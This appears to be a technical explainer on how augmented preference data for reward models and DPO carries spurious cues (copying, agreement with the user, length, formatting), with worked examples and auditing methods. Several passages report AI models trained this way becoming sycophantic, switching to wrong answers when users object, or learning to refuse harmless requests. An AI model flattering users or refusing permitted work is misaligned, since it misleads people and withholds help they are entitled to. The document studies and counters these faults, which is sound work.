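# Copying shortcuts and spurious cues in augmented preference data: how to find and repair them

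## Preference data, augmentation and shortcuts

Preference data are records of comparisons between pieces of text. Developers use them to steer a language model towards some kinds of answer and away from others, usually after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Each record, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen (the better) and one marked rejected (the worse). In early datasets people decided which response was better. Language models now often do this, and write the responses too. A procedure that generates hundreds of thousands of pairs makes them all in much the same way, which can leave patterns in the text that predict which response is marked chosen. A model trained on the pairs can then do well by relying on these patterns, without learning the intended preference, which is the quality that the dataset's makers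 wanted it to favour.

### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison yields an order and no score. To get from one to the other, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

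P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. A reward model is a language model refitted to output such a number. Developers train it by minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The difference in the brackets is the margin. The loss is 0.69 when the margin is zero, shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, and rises when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the margin, so a margin that comes from a longer answer reduces it as much as an equal margin that comes from a sounder one. Any reward that both responses share cancels out, so a feature of the prompt alone cannot make the model prefer one response. To affect the margin, a cue must differ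 between the two responses or fit one of them better than the other.

Developers train the policy, the model that people eventually use, to produce high-reward responses while staying close to its starting version, the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known result: the policy π that best balances reward against closeness to the reference model satisfies r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, β sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference model, and Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which is impractical to compute. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the margin. DPO uses the remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), as an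 implicit reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. A cue that lowers this loss for a reward model will therefore lower it for DPO as well.

### Why developers augment the data

Augmentation means adding pairs, or altering existing ones, by rule or with a language model instead of collecting new human judgments. Developers do this partly to save money. Rafailov and colleagues noted in 2023 that a model that already follows instructions can generate preference data for a target such as harmlessness, with a written rubric as the only human contribution. Developers also augment to cover situations that are rare in the existing pairs, such as long conversations, and to balance a known bias. In *RRM*, for example, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) paired prompts with responses written for other prompts, so that features like length and bold type would appear equally often in winning and losing responses.

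The term is deliberately broad here. It covers wholly synthetic pairs, responses edited by a program or a model, prompts with added context (such as a user profile or a list of grading criteria), and re-paired prompts like those just described.

A preference pair can contain very little human judgment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, the DPO data of OLMo 3, an openly documented family of language models. In 125,000 of the pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters (Qwen3-32B) wrote the chosen response and one with 0.6 billion (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected response. Nobody compared the two responses, since the label depends only on which model wrote each one. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 models, and the remaining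 10,000 pairs are multi-turn. Pairing a large model with a small one is simple and sensible, because the larger model usually writes the better answer, but it also makes every other difference between the two models a predictor of the label.

### Shortcuts and spurious cues

The idea that a learning system can succeed for the wrong reason is much older than preference training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the standard statement of it for neural networks in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, drawing mostly on image recognition. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use location, where a person would have used shape, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but no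 better than chance once the shapes moved.

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they work. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. In preference data, a spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not part of the intended preference, and a shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the dataset by using such cues.

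One of their cases resembles the machine-made pair. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. The same shortcut works on the OLMo 3 pairs, where a model can recognise which system wrote a response and combine that with how often that system's text is the chosen one.

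Whether a cue is spurious depends on what the model's makers want, so it can't be determined from the text alone. For example, repeating the user's words is a fault in an essay but is required in a transcription. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable criterion that a feature is spurious if changing it, while holding fixed everything that makes the response good, should leave the preference unchanged.

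### Three routes to an unearned win

Copying is the first shortcut to check for in augmented data, because augmentation easily introduces it. A copying rule favours the response that repeats more of some text in the input, such as the question, a profile or a rubric. If the rejected response in a pair answers a different question, the chosen response will usually share more words with the prompt, and counting shared words then recovers the label without judging whether the answer is right. The re-pairing that balances length and bold type can therefore make word overlap more predictive than it was before.

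In echoing, the model favours the response whose content agrees with what users believe or have said about themselves. The response need not reuse any of the user's words, and can simply say "you're right". *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses this as its leading illustration of a shortcut in a reward model. When most chosen responses in training agree with the user, the model learns to reward agreement and misranks test pairs in which the better response does not agree.

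The remaining route is a surface mark, a feature visible in the response alone. Length is the best-known example. Liu and Xiong's group give formatting and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:" as further examples. Another is the style of a particular source model, meaning the system or person that wrote the response. Tests that hide the prompt can find surface marks, but they will miss copying and echoing, which can only be seen by comparing the response with the prompt.

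The routes can overlap, most clearly in the OLMo 3 data. Blank and colleagues asked models factual multiple-choice questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. Yet only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn conversations. The user made a factual correction in eleven pairs, and none of the chosen responses in those pairs was preferred for giving in, so someone checking the pairs one by one for flattery would have found nothing wrong. The increase came from a difference between the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3-32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and a policy trained towards the larger model's responses and away from the smaller one's picked up that difference. When the researchers trained on these strong-versus-weak pairs alone, the rate was 35%; with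 the labels reversed, it was 0.6%. The reversal is strong evidence because the prompts and texts stayed the same and only the direction of the preference changed.

### Two features in a hundred pairs

A hypothetical set of 100 preference pairs illustrates what a model can and cannot learn from preference data. The responses in each pair differ in quality, which is the intended preference, and in length. The chosen response is higher in quality in all 100 pairs. It is also longer in 80 pairs and shorter in the other 20.

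A rule that always picks the longer response scores 80%, while one that always picks the better response scores 100%. The two rules give identical answers on the 80 pairs where the better response is also longer, so only the other 20 pairs provide evidence about which rule a model has learned.

Without those 20, the features agree everywhere. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, a × quality + b × length, and the chosen response leads by one unit on each. The margin is then a + b in every pair. Weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) produce the same margin and therefore the same loss, however many pairs there are. Liu and Xiong's group prove more generally that when the quality signal and the artifact correlate perfectly, ordinary reward-model training cannot determine whether the artifact influences the label.

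Even with the 20 pairs restored, the model at first learns to reward length as well as quality. If a lead counts as +1 and a deficit as −1, the chosen response leads on average by 1 on quality and 0.6 on length. All margins start at zero, so the first training steps add weight in proportion to these averages, and length gains weight at 60% of the rate of quality. Later, the 20 pairs in which the chosen response is shorter have smaller margins, so each has a larger effect on the updates, and length's share of the margin shrinks. This decline assumes that the model can measure quality without error.

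Suppose instead that the model judges quality correctly in 75% of pairs, and that its mistakes are unrelated to length. The reward that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss weights each feature by the logarithm of its odds of pointing to the chosen response. That weight is log(75/25), or about 1.10, for the model's judgement of quality and log(80/20), or about 1.39, for length. The reward that minimises this loss therefore follows length wherever the two conflict. More pairs from the same source would only make the estimates of the two weights more precise.

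Moya and colleagues derive a general version for DPO, assuming that the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of features and that margins are small. Training then settles where Σθ = (2/β)μ, where θ holds the weights that training has added, μ is the chosen response's average lead on each feature, and Σ describes how those leads vary together. Spurious features "generically" end up with some weight if chosen responses carry more of the cue on average, or if leads on the cue correlate with leads on quality. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that both conditions are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from it doesn't remove the reliance on the cue.

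"Generically" allows exceptions, and the hundred pairs with perfectly legible quality are one of them. With their numbers, the equation puts all the weight on quality, but with the three-in-four reading, it gives length the larger share. This difference helps resolve an apparent disagreement in the literature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat strong but imperfect correlation as a shortage of evidence that unlimited data could in principle fix, whereas Moya and colleagues treat the resulting error as permanent. Both can be right, depending largely on how well the model reads the intended quality compared with how well the cue stands in for it. For qualities like factual accuracy, it would be rash to assume that the reading is nearly perfect.

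### Why a held-out split misses the problem

The routine check on a trained model is to measure its accuracy on a random part of the data held out of training. This catches memorisation but not shortcuts, because the same process produced both parts of the data and the cue predicts the label equally well in each. In the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues, shape, location and a count of white pixels are each enough to classify the held-out images, so accuracy on them doesn't show which one the network uses.

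If we draw 100 more of the invented pairs from the same source, the model that relies on length scores 80%, while a model that ignores length and judges quality correctly three times in four scores 75%. A developer who keeps the model with the higher held-out accuracy will therefore keep the shortcut. On pairs where length has no relation to quality, the first model drops to 50% and the second stays at 75%.

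Moya and colleagues found the same pattern at larger scale when they used DPO to train a language model to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and similar details were only correlated with the answer in training. Accuracy was 92% on new pairs of the same kind, 74% when the irrelevant details were no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. The setting is artificial, which also makes the cause of the drop clear.

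Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used real responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that rates each response for truthfulness and instruction-following. They labelled pairs by a fixed formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and varied how closely the two ratings correlated in training.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation in the test | Accuracy, negative correlation in the test |
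|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column barely moves. The gap between the columns doubles from about 5 points to about 10, but some of it is there even at zero correlation, so training correlation cannot explain all of it. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the two ratings correlate at 0.63. Both features count towards the reward in this experiment, so a model can give the wrong relative weight to two things its makers want, even when no surface mark is involved.

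A score below 50% is even more informative, because difficulty alone would only push a model towards 50%. To score lower, the model has to systematically prefer the worse response. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on a four-billion-parameter base and tested it on RM-Bench, which grades its pairs by difficulty. The model ranked 91.3% of the Easy pairs correctly but only 41.3% of the Hard ones, where superficial features are a poor guide to quality.

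Held-out tests are even less likely to reveal a shortcut when the pairs are machine-made, because one rule often sets every label. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response in OLMo 3's strong-versus-weak pairs, so the same would be true of any tenth that a developer held out. A model that only recognised the writer could get a near-perfect score on that tenth. To expose such a model, an auditor has to test it on pairs in which the cue doesn't indicate the better response, or hide part of the input and check whether the label is still predictable.

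## Recording how each pair was made and checking the files

To test for a shortcut, an auditor needs to know which cues the data might contain, and most cues come from how the pairs were made. An audit can therefore start with two simple steps that need no trained model. The auditor records how the chosen and rejected responses in each subset were produced, then checks the text exactly as the model will receive it for unplanned differences between the two.

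### What to write down for each subset

Preference datasets usually mix subsets made in different ways, so each subset needs its own entry. The auditor records which model or person wrote each response, what that writer could see, what editing followed, who or what decided the label, and which pairs a filter then removed. The auditor then works out the simplest rule that would pick the chosen response without judging its quality, and adds it as the last line of the entry.

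Each pair's record needs separate lines for the writer and the labeller, because the same texts can carry different labels. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, answered 60,000 prompts with two models, Gemma-2-9B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and labelled the pairs in two ways. In one version a reward model picked the better response, and about 70% of the chosen responses came from Gemma. In the other, Gemma's response was always the chosen one, so the two versions differed in about 30% of their labels. They trained a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, on each version and compared its answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests. Its length-adjusted win rate was 14.2% before training, 20.0% after training on the reward model's labels and 10.3% after training on the fixed ones. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the fixed labels did slightly better (14.9% against 13.6%). The models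 trained on fixed labels also picked up stylistic differences between the two writers, such as the use of emojis.

The input used to write a response can also differ from the prompt in the finished file. In *Same Semantics, Different Paths*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read long documents from images of their pages, which takes fewer tokens than text. The model wrote the chosen response from the document's text and the rejected response from only the page images. The training pair then combined both responses with the images, so the finished pairs don't show that the responses were written from different inputs. In this case, the training was meant to teach the difference, because the researchers wanted answers from images to be as good as answers from text. The model's score on a reading benchmark rose from 35.1 to 53.8.

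Six constructions cover most augmented pairs:

| How the pair is made | What may differ besides the intended quality | Simplest rule that picks the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model writes the chosen response and a weaker one the rejected | Length, formatting, vocabulary, each model's habits | Recognise the stronger model |
| One model answers twice, under opposite instructions | Tone, and words prompted by the instructions | Pick the tone that fits the positive instruction |
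| A model critiques and revises its own response, and the revision is chosen | Stock openings, added caveats, refusals | Pick the text that reads like a revision |
| A program or model damages a good response, and the original is chosen | Marks left by the editing | Avoid the text that looks edited |
| Only the writer of the chosen response has the user's profile or a rubric | Words and facts from the profile or rubric | Pick the response that repeats more of it |
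| The chosen response answers the prompt and the rejected one answers a different prompt | Topic and shared words | Pick the response that shares more words with the prompt |

Pairs in which a stronger model's response is chosen over a weaker model's are the easiest to recognise in a record. In the best dataset from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), every chosen response came from Qwen-2.5-3B and every rejected one from Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The benefit of such pairs varies. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training on pairs from one fixed larger and smaller model changed average benchmark scores by between about −1.0 and +1.6 points.

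### Opposite instructions

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein et al., 2023) introduced the idea of building a pair from opposite instructions. To make a pair about harmlessness, it gave a language model the same conversation twice. A few words in parentheses just before the assistant's turn described the assistant as harmless in one copy and harmful in the other. The response to the harmless prompt was labelled as chosen without anyone checking whether it was better.

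Yang and colleagues wanted the two prompts to push the model in opposite directions on the target quality but otherwise look as similar as possible, to avoid biases unrelated to that quality. They advised that making the prompts similar often deserves more effort than making them push in opposite directions. For story outlines, they started every response with the same words to secure the format. This also rules out a cue in the first few tokens.

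A label set this way can be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that the positive prompt doesn't guarantee the better response, because models understand instructions imperfectly and sampling is random. Yang and colleagues' own figures give this some support. They trained preference models on their constructed pairs and compared them with people's choices on 2,000 pairs. For harmlessness, the models matched people's choices 52.4% of the time when a 7-billion-parameter model had written the training pairs and 55.9% when a 30-billion-parameter model had, where chance is 50%. The usual alternative at the time, asking the same language model to compare two ordinary samples, did worse (35.6% and 45.7%), and people still rated the policies trained with RLCD as equal to or better than the alternatives.

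Yang and colleagues also kept their pairs and had the language model relabel them. With the smaller model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the constructed labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. With the larger model this fell to 55%, and for story outlines GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the relabelled data 64% of the time. Constructed labels seem to have been better mainly when the judge was weak. Current judges are far stronger than either of those models, so an auditor can have one relabel a few hundred pairs from each constructed subset, then read any pairs where its label differs from the constructed one.

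### Critique and revision

Critique and revision became well known through *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), although they didn't build their preference pairs from it. A model answered a request designed to elicit harmful content, criticised its answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. They used the rewritten answers for ordinary fine-tuning. For the preference data, the fine-tuned model gave two answers to each prompt and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle, so both answers in a pair came from the same process.

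Later developers paired the draft with the revision. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes a preference set of about 21,300 examples in which the revision is chosen and the first draft rejected. The revisions could begin with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response", so the developers added worked examples to the prompt to discourage this. Such an opening identifies the chosen response within a few words. Checking that the revisions are safer wouldn't reveal this cue, because a safer revision can still contain the phrase.

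The other cue in this construction is refusal, and better prompting won't remove it. Many of the requests invited harmful answers, so drafts will often comply where revisions refuse. A model trained on such pairs can learn to prefer refusals, even of harmless requests, unless the dataset also has pairs in which the refusal is the rejected response.

### Damaged text and user profiles

Damaging a good response to make the rejected one leaves far fewer differences of style, since the two texts share most of their words. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the RM-Bench benchmark's chat pairs were built this way. GPT-4o wrote the chosen response, and the benchmark's makers injected errors into it to get the rejected one, in some cases changing a single word. People then verified that the first was correct and the second incorrect. Training sets of thousands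 of pairs rarely get this human check, and without it some of the edits may not make the response worse.

If the writers of the two responses in a pair knew different things about the user, a model can pick the preferred response by detecting whom it was written for. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) had to avoid this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, where they simulated users with known tastes. If they had generated separate responses for each user, a single direction in the model's internal representation could have identified the right ones without any information about individual tastes. So they generated one pool of 1,200 responses and had all the users judge it.

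### The record for an invented dataset

The running example is an invented dataset of 10,000 pairs. Its makers want an assistant that answers correctly and usefully, and that considers a user's circumstances when they matter to the question. One model, here called the main model, wrote every response except the damaged ones. In subset B, the stored prompt includes a short profile, such as "vegetarian, works as a nurse, lives in Leeds", but the main model received the profile only when it wrote the chosen response.

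| Subset (invented) | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Source of the label | Simplest rule to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | Main model | Main model, second sample | A person's judgement | None built in; try length first |
| B | 3,000 | Main model, with the profile | Main model, without the profile | Construction | Pick the response that repeats more of the profile |
| C | 3,000 | Main model | Second model's damaged copy of the chosen response | Construction | Avoid the text that looks edited |

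The record shows that people compared the responses in only 40% of the pairs. An average over all 10,000 pairs would be hard to interpret, because a rule that detects editing should do well on C and no better than chance on A and B, and averaging would hide most of its success on C. The auditor therefore has to run every check on each subset separately.

### A formatting fault that gave away the label

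A record made from the developers' plans won't include their programming mistakes. One such mistake affected LoRe (Low-Rank Reward Modeling), a method for fitting a reward model to many users at once. LoRe learns a small set of reward directions that all users share and weights for how much each user cares about each direction. Eldagla and colleagues used the code released by LoRe's developers to compare their own method with LoRe.

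That code stored each chosen response as a string (plain text) but each rejected response as a list. A chat template then joined the prompt and response into the single text that a model reads, printing the list as it would appear in a Python program. In an invented example, the chosen response would appear as `Use a sharp knife.` and the rejected one as `['Use a blunt knife.']`. The brackets and quotation marks alone were enough to identify the rejected response in every pair.

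Held-out accuracy was about 0.98 because the held-out pairs had gone through the same code. LoRe is meant to find several directions along which users can differ, but the fault made them all converge on the one that detected the formatting.

Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides identically. They also discarded 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns, a little over 1%, because their lists of rejected responses were empty and the model had received a bare `[]` as the worse answer. Accuracy then fell to about 0.59, matching the pretrained reward model that LoRe was meant to improve on, and the directions no longer collapsed into one. Their correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the same fault explains the higher accuracies in the original paper. The fault came from preprocessing rather than deliberate augmentation, but a model can learn an accidental cue in the same way as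 one introduced by augmentation.

An accuracy of 0.98 was itself a reason for suspicion. The pretrained reward model and Eldagla and colleagues' improved version scored between 0.59 and 0.71 on the two datasets of human choices they studied, and people's preferences are probably too varied for any model to score near 0.98. A comparison with the pretrained model should have raised the same doubt, but the released code also mistakenly took that model's reward direction from an internal layer instead of from the part that produces the score, so the baseline was meaningless too. A score of 0.98 would stand out less on machine-made pairs, where one rule may set every label.

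### An answer format that gave away the label

The text itself can contain the same kind of giveaway. RewardBench is a public benchmark for comparing reward models. Wang and colleagues report that in its mathematics pairs, the correct solution gives its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame, while the incorrect solution gives it after the heading "# Answer". They cite this as one reason they stopped evaluating on RewardBench. Another is that it uses GPT-4 to decide some of the correct labels, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

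Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found the pattern in all the mathematics pairs. When they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the accuracy of leading reward models could fall from above 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on format would have dropped to nearly zero, so these models were also judging the solutions. But a fall that large means the swap changed the outcome in at least a fifth of the pairs. The test can't show where a model learned to rely on format. Boxed answers are common in mathematical writing, so it could have learned this from other data.

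### Checks on the files

Both faults are easy to find by reading the final text. The auditor should generate that text with the same code the training run will use, then read a few dozen pairs from each subset with invisible characters and special markers displayed. A dataset viewer that shows the original fields isn't enough, because LoRe's brackets appeared only when the template ran.

Counting comes next. For any string, such as a bracket, an opening phrase or a heading, let a be the number of pairs in which only the chosen response contains it, b the number in which only the rejected response does, and n the number of pairs. A rule that uses the string where it can and guesses elsewhere has an accuracy of

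½ + |a − b| / (2n)

If the string is unrelated to the label, a and b should be about equal, and z = (a − b) / √(a + b) will usually lie between −2 and 2. Out of 10,000 unrelated strings, about 450 should still fall outside that range by chance, so an auditor should confirm any string found this way on pairs that weren't used in the search.

Suppose that in subset C of the invented dataset, 600 of the 3,000 damaged responses open with "Here is the edited response:" and no chosen response does. Then a = 0, b = 600 and z is about −24, so the difference is not due to chance. The rule is right in all 600 pairs where the phrase occurs, but it scores 60% on C and only 53% on all 10,000 pairs, a result that would be easy to dismiss. The auditor removes the phrase from the responses and keeps the pairs.

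It helps to count first and last tokens separately, because openings tend to carry traces of the instructions and a missing ending can mean that a response hit a length limit. If one side of the pairs hits the limit more often, a model can learn to prefer whichever text is finished. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which covers judging actions in a computer interface from before-and-after screenshots, describes sensible filters. Its developers kept only complete responses in the required format, removed duplicates, and confirmed that every remaining pair had all four required fields, the right label and matching images. This left 559 valid pairs from 880 starting cases. None of these filters tests the quality of the reasoning, and the developers note that a response with the correct verdict may still explain it badly.

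Pairs labelled by people need the same checks. PRISM is a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that some of its responses repeat the prompt word for word. The paper mentions them when discussing ratings that make no sense, such as high scores for obvious failures. Any pair in which such a response won would directly reward copying. The paper also describes an annotator who rated a minimal greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, so the label on a pair of nearly identical responses may be little more than noise. In the invented dataset, the auditor would search subset A for responses that repeat the prompt and for pairs of nearly identical responses.

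The average difference in length is a poor summary because a modest average can hide a long tail. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the 80th percentile for its two main kinds of pairs. It was 564 tokens for pairs in which the larger model's response was always chosen, so in a fifth of those pairs the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer. It was 538 tokens for pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, so using a judge hardly reduced the cue. The developers applied length control during DPO and accepted some loss of performance in exchange for shorter answers. No length check would have caught LoRe's fault, since two brackets and two quotation marks add only four characters.

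Duplicate prompts matter more when one model writes all the chosen responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* took its prompts from the Tülu 3 dataset, which repeated about 6,000 of them. The repeats did little harm in Tülu 3 because many models had answered the prompts, so each repeat could give a new pair. This was no longer true when a single model wrote every chosen response, so the researchers removed the repeats, leaving 264,806 pairs.

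Pairs from the same prompt also spoil a held-out test if they fall on both sides of the split, because a model can memorise which response wins. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this in their simulated data by holding out whole prompts with all their responses. The auditor should do the same in subset C, particularly if the second model made several damaged copies of one response.

### A simple classifier for unknown cues

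To look for strings they didn't think to count, the auditor can fit a classifier to character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. A basic version puts the two responses in each pair in random order, subtracts one response's n-gram counts from the other's, and fits a logistic regression to predict which response was chosen. This takes minutes on an ordinary computer. The n-grams with the largest weights are the ones the classifier relied on most to predict the label. For LoRe's pairs, they would have been `['` and `']`.

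A high classifier score doesn't prove that the pairs are faulty, because words can also reflect quality. In harmlessness pairs, for example, a classifier might rely on insults in the rejected responses. The auditor has to read the n-grams and decide whether the makers would want the model to use them as cues.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested an audit that combines several such statistics on features whose status the researchers already knew. In two cases, they had planted a token that predicted the label. Scores on text with the words scrambled missed it both times, with an AUC of 0.51 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The planted features correlated at about 0.6 with the output of a character n-gram classifier, above the 0.5 at which the audit raises a flag, while two genuine quality features reached only 0.22 and 0.13. Length and formatting statistics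 explained at least 89% of the variation for the planted token, but the researchers had included an indicator for the token among those statistics, which an auditor can't do for an unknown cue.

The researchers separated planted features from genuine ones by comparing only items that matched on the suspect feature. The AUC of the planted features fell from about 0.70 to 0.50, while that of the genuine ones hardly changed. An auditor can run a similar check by testing whether a classifier still beats chance on pairs whose two responses have the same length or the same opening.

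In a larger set of criteria, the audit wrongly flagged none of the 112 that measured quality, but its statistics caught only 6 of the 68 that did not. A separate blind review of what each criterion measured identified the other 62. A clean result from an n-gram classifier is therefore weak evidence that a subset is free of cues. In subset B, for example, the chosen response may mention Leeds for one user and Oslo for the next, so no single n-gram gains much weight. The rule recorded for B, to pick the response that repeats more of the profile, could still identify the chosen response almost every time.

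## Hiding part of the input

An n-gram classifier only finds cues that appear as particular strings of characters. The models that developers train on preference pairs can pick up subtler cues, so the auditor next runs a partial-input test with a model of that kind. The auditor hides a part of every pair that the label should depend on, trains the model on the rest, and counts how often it still picks the chosen response. For example, a reward model that never sees the question can't check whether an answer addresses it. If that model still picks the chosen response in nine pairs out of ten, a model that does see the question would gain little accuracy by learning to make that check.

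### Running the test

The auditor first decides what the label should depend on. For ordinary questions and answers that is the prompt, for questions about images it is the image, and for personalised answers it is the user's profile. Hiding the second half of each response tests whether the label depends on how an answer ends, which matters for proofs and calculations. Writing down in advance what score would be worrying makes the result harder to explain away afterwards.

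The auditor hides part of the input by replacing it with the same short placeholder in every pair, in both the training and the held-out data. The responses may still reveal some of the hidden part. For example, an answer that begins "To convert miles to kilometres" reveals most of the question, so a model given only the responses can often infer much of the prompt.

The auditor then trains a new model on the reduced pairs, with the same starting weights, split, number of updates and amount of tuning as the full-input model. Models that read both responses together, instead of scoring each one alone, need a further precaution because they can learn to favour a position. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose between two descriptions of the emotions in a video. A judge trained on a single order scored 79.7 in one order and 30.9 in the other, so they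 trained and tested in both orders. It is also worth hiding both responses from such judges and keeping only the prompt. Accuracy above 50% then means that the order of the responses predicts the label.

The partial score needs comparing with both chance and full-input accuracy. A plain ratio of the two accuracies gives the model credit for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this when testing how much a model needs the images in visual questions:

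share kept = (partial accuracy − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

Without the images, a model kept similar shares of its accuracy on two visual benchmarks, 83% on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. Corrected for chance, the shares were 27% and 66%. Chance is 50% for preference pairs, so a model that scores 80% on the full input and 60% on part of it keeps a third of its above-chance accuracy, even though 60% is three quarters of 80%.

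The last step, as in the earlier checks, is to report every subset separately.

### Where the test comes from

Researchers developed the test for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For SNLI, a widely used dataset, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. They had the label before they wrote, much as a model does when a developer asks it for a harmless answer and then for a harmful one.

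In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 52% to 54%, against about 35% for the most common label. The classifier could do this because the workers had habits in how they wrote each kind of hypothesis. To contradict a caption, they often used words like "nobody" or "no". To write something that followed from it, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animals" for "dogs".

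Gururangan's group then used the classifier to split the test set into easy examples, which it got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 86.5% on the whole test set but only 72.7% on the hard examples. Accuracy on the whole test set had therefore overstated how well these models could compare two sentences.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their hypothesis-only model reached about 69% accuracy on SNLI. It also did better than always guessing the most common label on several other datasets, including some where people had judged sentences they hadn't written. Such cues therefore often arise when people write sentences to fit a given label, but they have other sources too, so human-labelled pairs also need the test.

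### Retraining compared with rescoring

A quicker method is to remove part of the input and score the same pairs with a finished reward model. This measures how much that particular model depends on the missing part, whereas retraining measures how well the remaining text can predict the label, which is a property of the dataset. The rescoring result also includes any change in the scores that occurs because the shortened input is unlike those the model was trained on.

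Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, did both with reward models that compare answers to questions about images. They used three public preference datasets and tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset:

| Training input | Test input | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text | Images and text | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Text only | Text only | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
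| Images and text | Text only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Retraining without images lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Rescoring the finished model without images lowered it by up to 4.6 points, so an auditor who only rescored would have overestimated how much the VLFeedback labels depend on the images.

POVID's near-perfect text-only score probably comes from how its makers built the pairs. They created the rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones, and these details often described things the question hadn't asked about. A model can learn to reject the answer with irrelevant description without checking it against the picture. Differences in length explain little of the score, because text-only accuracy stayed high when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

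These text-only rules didn't carry over from one dataset to another. Even with images, the reward models averaged 91.4% on their own datasets but 68.1% on the other two, and the model trained on POVID fell to 47.8% in one case.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, used a strong public reward model to rescore preference pairs after replacing each pair's prompt with prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The margins stayed centred near their original values, and they conclude that the responses alone largely determined the margins. The result shows that fit to the prompt did little to separate the responses in those pairs, so the pairs provided little training in judging that fit. It doesn't quite show that the model ignores prompts, because both responses in an ordinary pair address the same question and become equally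 irrelevant when the question changes, so the lost relevance cancels out of the margin.

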